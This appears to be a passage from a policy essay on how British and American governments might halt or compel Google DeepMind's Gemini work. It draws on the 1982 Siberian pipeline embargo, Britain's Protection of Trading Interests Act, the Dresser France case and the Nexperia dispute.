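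Britain has a law for resisting American orders, and used it against President Reagan in 1982. The Soviet Union was building a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe, with turbines and compressors from European companies. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, Reagan banned American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviets. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made such equipment under American licences.

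Contracts made the wider ban easier to impose. Since the early 1950s, the United States had required foreign buyers of American technology to promise to follow U.S. rules when reselling it or products made with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982).

Britain responded with the *Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980*. The Act applies when a foreign country's measures for "regulating or controlling international trade" threaten British trading interests through their effect on what people doing business in Britain do outside the foreign country. A minister can then forbid anyone doing business in Britain to comply with the measures.

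Lord Cockfield, the trade secretary, applied the Act to the American rules on 30 June. On 2 August he forbade four companies to obey them. Three were subsidiaries of American companies, and the fourth was John Brown Engineering, whose turbine factory was in Clydebank, a Scottish town with almost 20% unemployment. According to Hansard (1982), Parliament's official record, Lord Cockfield told the House of Lords that the embargo was "repugnant in international law" but that he had no wish to escalate the dispute.

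John Brown was in much the same position as London would be. It had agreed to supply 21 turbines but had only six of the rotors, their main moving parts, which came from the American company General Electric. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982) warned that losing the contract would bankrupt the factory, and that losing access to American parts might too. Its analysts also thought most of the European companies would have obeyed Washington if their own governments had not intervened.

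On 9 September 1982 a Soviet ship left Glasgow with six turbines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR* (1982). The United States then barred the company John Brown from buying American oil and gas equipment and technology. It could have cut the company off from all American goods, but an official said this "could destroy the firm, and the British are good allies" (newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive). Reagan lifted the sanctions in November. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, said this freed John Brown from "heavy penalties" (Hansard).

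The British direction let John Brown deliver what it already had, but it could not get the company the other 15 rotors. A direction to Google's British companies would have the same weakness. It could forbid them to dismiss the London researchers or close Waltham Cross because of an American order, but it could not make Google's American parent reconnect London to the data centres in Iowa.

The Act covers only foreign measures that regulate international trade. An American export control clearly qualifies, but a ban on training large models may not. A foreign company commits no offence under section 1 or 2 by what it does outside Britain, so Google LLC could act from California to cut off the London office without breaking a direction. The only punishment under the Act is a fine, whereas an American executive who defied a sanctions order could go to prison.

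Section 2 of the Act might be more useful to a minister who wanted to obstruct Washington. It lets ministers forbid people in Britain from giving commercial documents or information to foreign authorities if the demand would harm British sovereignty or security. American officials who wanted records from the London office might then have to ask the British government for them.

The pipeline case also involved a willing customer, the Soviet Union, which would still pay for turbines after Washington objected. DeepMind's London researchers sell their work only to other Alphabet companies, which the American government would have ordered to stop. Unless the British government or a new investor replaced those companies as the customer, a new version of Gemini would have no users.

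### Would Britain want to keep the work alive?

Ministers resisted the embargo in 1982 because British companies had won pipeline contracts worth more than £200 million (Hansard) and the government thought the danger from Soviet gas was small. French, Italian and West German leaders also opposed the embargo.

An AI halt would put British ministers in a harder position. If the US government stopped Gemini because tests showed it was dangerous, Britain's AI Security Institute would want to see the evidence and might well agree. Ministers would be very unlikely to spend billions continuing work that their own scientists feared. Ministers also depend on American companies for the models that protect government software.

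The British government would have more reason to help if Washington's motive was political, such as punishing Google for refusing a military contract. Even then, its cheapest response would be to give up Gemini and try to keep the researchers in Britain. It could fund the London office's scientific projects, help staff start companies and speed up visas for researchers leaving California. London would remain an important centre of AI research, but the British government would not own a frontier laboratory.

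### Both governments order a stop

A joint order would remove most of the gaps in the other cases. On the first day, American officials would stop the training runs and British officials would close the London office. Google could not move the work between London and California. The British regulations would also be easier to defend in court, because closing the office would no longer look pointless.

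Even if both governments ordered a halt, their orders could expire at different times. British emergency regulations last 30 days, while the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have allowed final orders of up to 90 days. If Britain's order expired first, DeepMind could resume research in London, though without American machines. If the American order expired first, training would resume and only London would remain closed. The governments would also need the same definition of frontier work, or Google could do in one country what the other had banned.

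Officials would also have to decide whether to allow safety research. A complete ban on using the weights would stop the London researchers and the AI Security Institute from studying the model that had caused the alarm. If the governments made an exception for safety testing, they would have to keep some copies running and check what staff did with them. That would probably be worthwhile, but the halt would no longer be complete.

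Over a year, the main danger would come from other countries and companies. A researcher might move to Paris, Zurich or Singapore, where neither order would fully apply. Washington could still bind Google there, but not a new company with foreign investors. If the orders covered only Google, its staff could join a competitor without leaving London or California. The two governments would need to stop every frontier developer in both countries, and then persuade other governments, especially China's, to do the same.

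The orders would have authority, would cover both people and machines, and could take effect within a day. Google itself would have almost nowhere to continue the work. This is the only one of the four cases that comes close to all four kinds of stop, although nobody could prove that every copy of the weights was out of use.

Reaching such an agreement might be slow. When Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions, the allies had just agreed to study a common approach to trade with the Soviet bloc. Thatcher had wanted this throughout the summer, but it took five months of public quarrelling. Those governments disagreed about whether there was a danger, so two governments looking at the same alarming test results might agree much faster.

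### One forbids the work and the other demands it

If Britain banned work on Gemini while the Pentagon demanded it, Google could probably obey both by stopping work in London and continuing in America. Work on classified American systems usually requires US citizens with security clearances, so the London staff probably do little of it. The Pentagon could also use the Defense Production Act to put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. The British ban would achieve no more than it would without the Pentagon's demand, and it might achieve less, because American officials would have a military reason to help Google replace the London staff.

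If Britain forbade Google to develop Gemini anywhere, Google could not obey both governments. Its chips, its leaders and most of its staff are in America, and an executive there would have far more to fear from American prosecutors. Google would almost certainly continue the work and accept fines or a ban in Britain. On the first day, its lawyers would probably tell the London office to stop. Within a month, the dispute would be between governments, as the Apple dispute was. After a year, Britain would probably have narrowed its order or lost much of Google's business there.

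The opposite conflict has a close precedent in Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dallas-based Dresser Industries that had contracted to make 21 compressors for the Siberian pipeline. In August 1982 its American parent ordered it to stop, while the French government ordered it to deliver, using a 1959 law that lets the state requisition a company's services. According to *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), Dresser asked an American judge to block the penalties in advance and lost. A French ship then left Le Havre with three finished compressors, and the US government immediately barred Dresser France from receiving any American goods, services or technology. It softened the penalty within weeks.

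Dresser France obeyed the government that controlled its factory, even though its owner had told it not to. Google's British companies might likewise obey Parliament if it ordered them to keep working for, say, the Ministry of Defence. Ministers would need a new law for this, like the one they used for the steelworks at Scunthorpe, because the 1980 Act only forbids companies from complying with foreign rules.

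The result would depend on what was already in Britain. Three compressors were ready in France, and once they had been loaded onto the ship, the Americans could not stop them. The nearest equivalent would be a finished model on a disconnected British server. In September 2025 Google announced a £400 million contract to provide the Ministry of Defence with a secure, disconnected cloud. If that cloud includes Gemini, the ministry could keep using the version it already had after Washington told Google to stop. But it would get no updates or repairs from America, and British researchers could not train the model's successor.

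Nexperia shows what can happen when such a conflict lasts. A Dutch court suspended its chief executive and put its shares under a trustee's control, but the company's Chinese arm kept operating separately. By September 2026 that arm had rebuilt much of its supply chain, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. In November the court ordered Wingtech and the Chinese arm to stop interfering with the Dutch company (Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026)). Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet.

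Nexperia could split into two working halves because each had something to produce. The Chinese arm had a plant in Dongguan that had handled about 70% of the company's shipments. If Google DeepMind split in the same way, the American half would have the data centres, the weights and the money. An American ban would therefore end Gemini's training, whatever Britain demanded, and the British half could only run old copies of the model until its machines failed.
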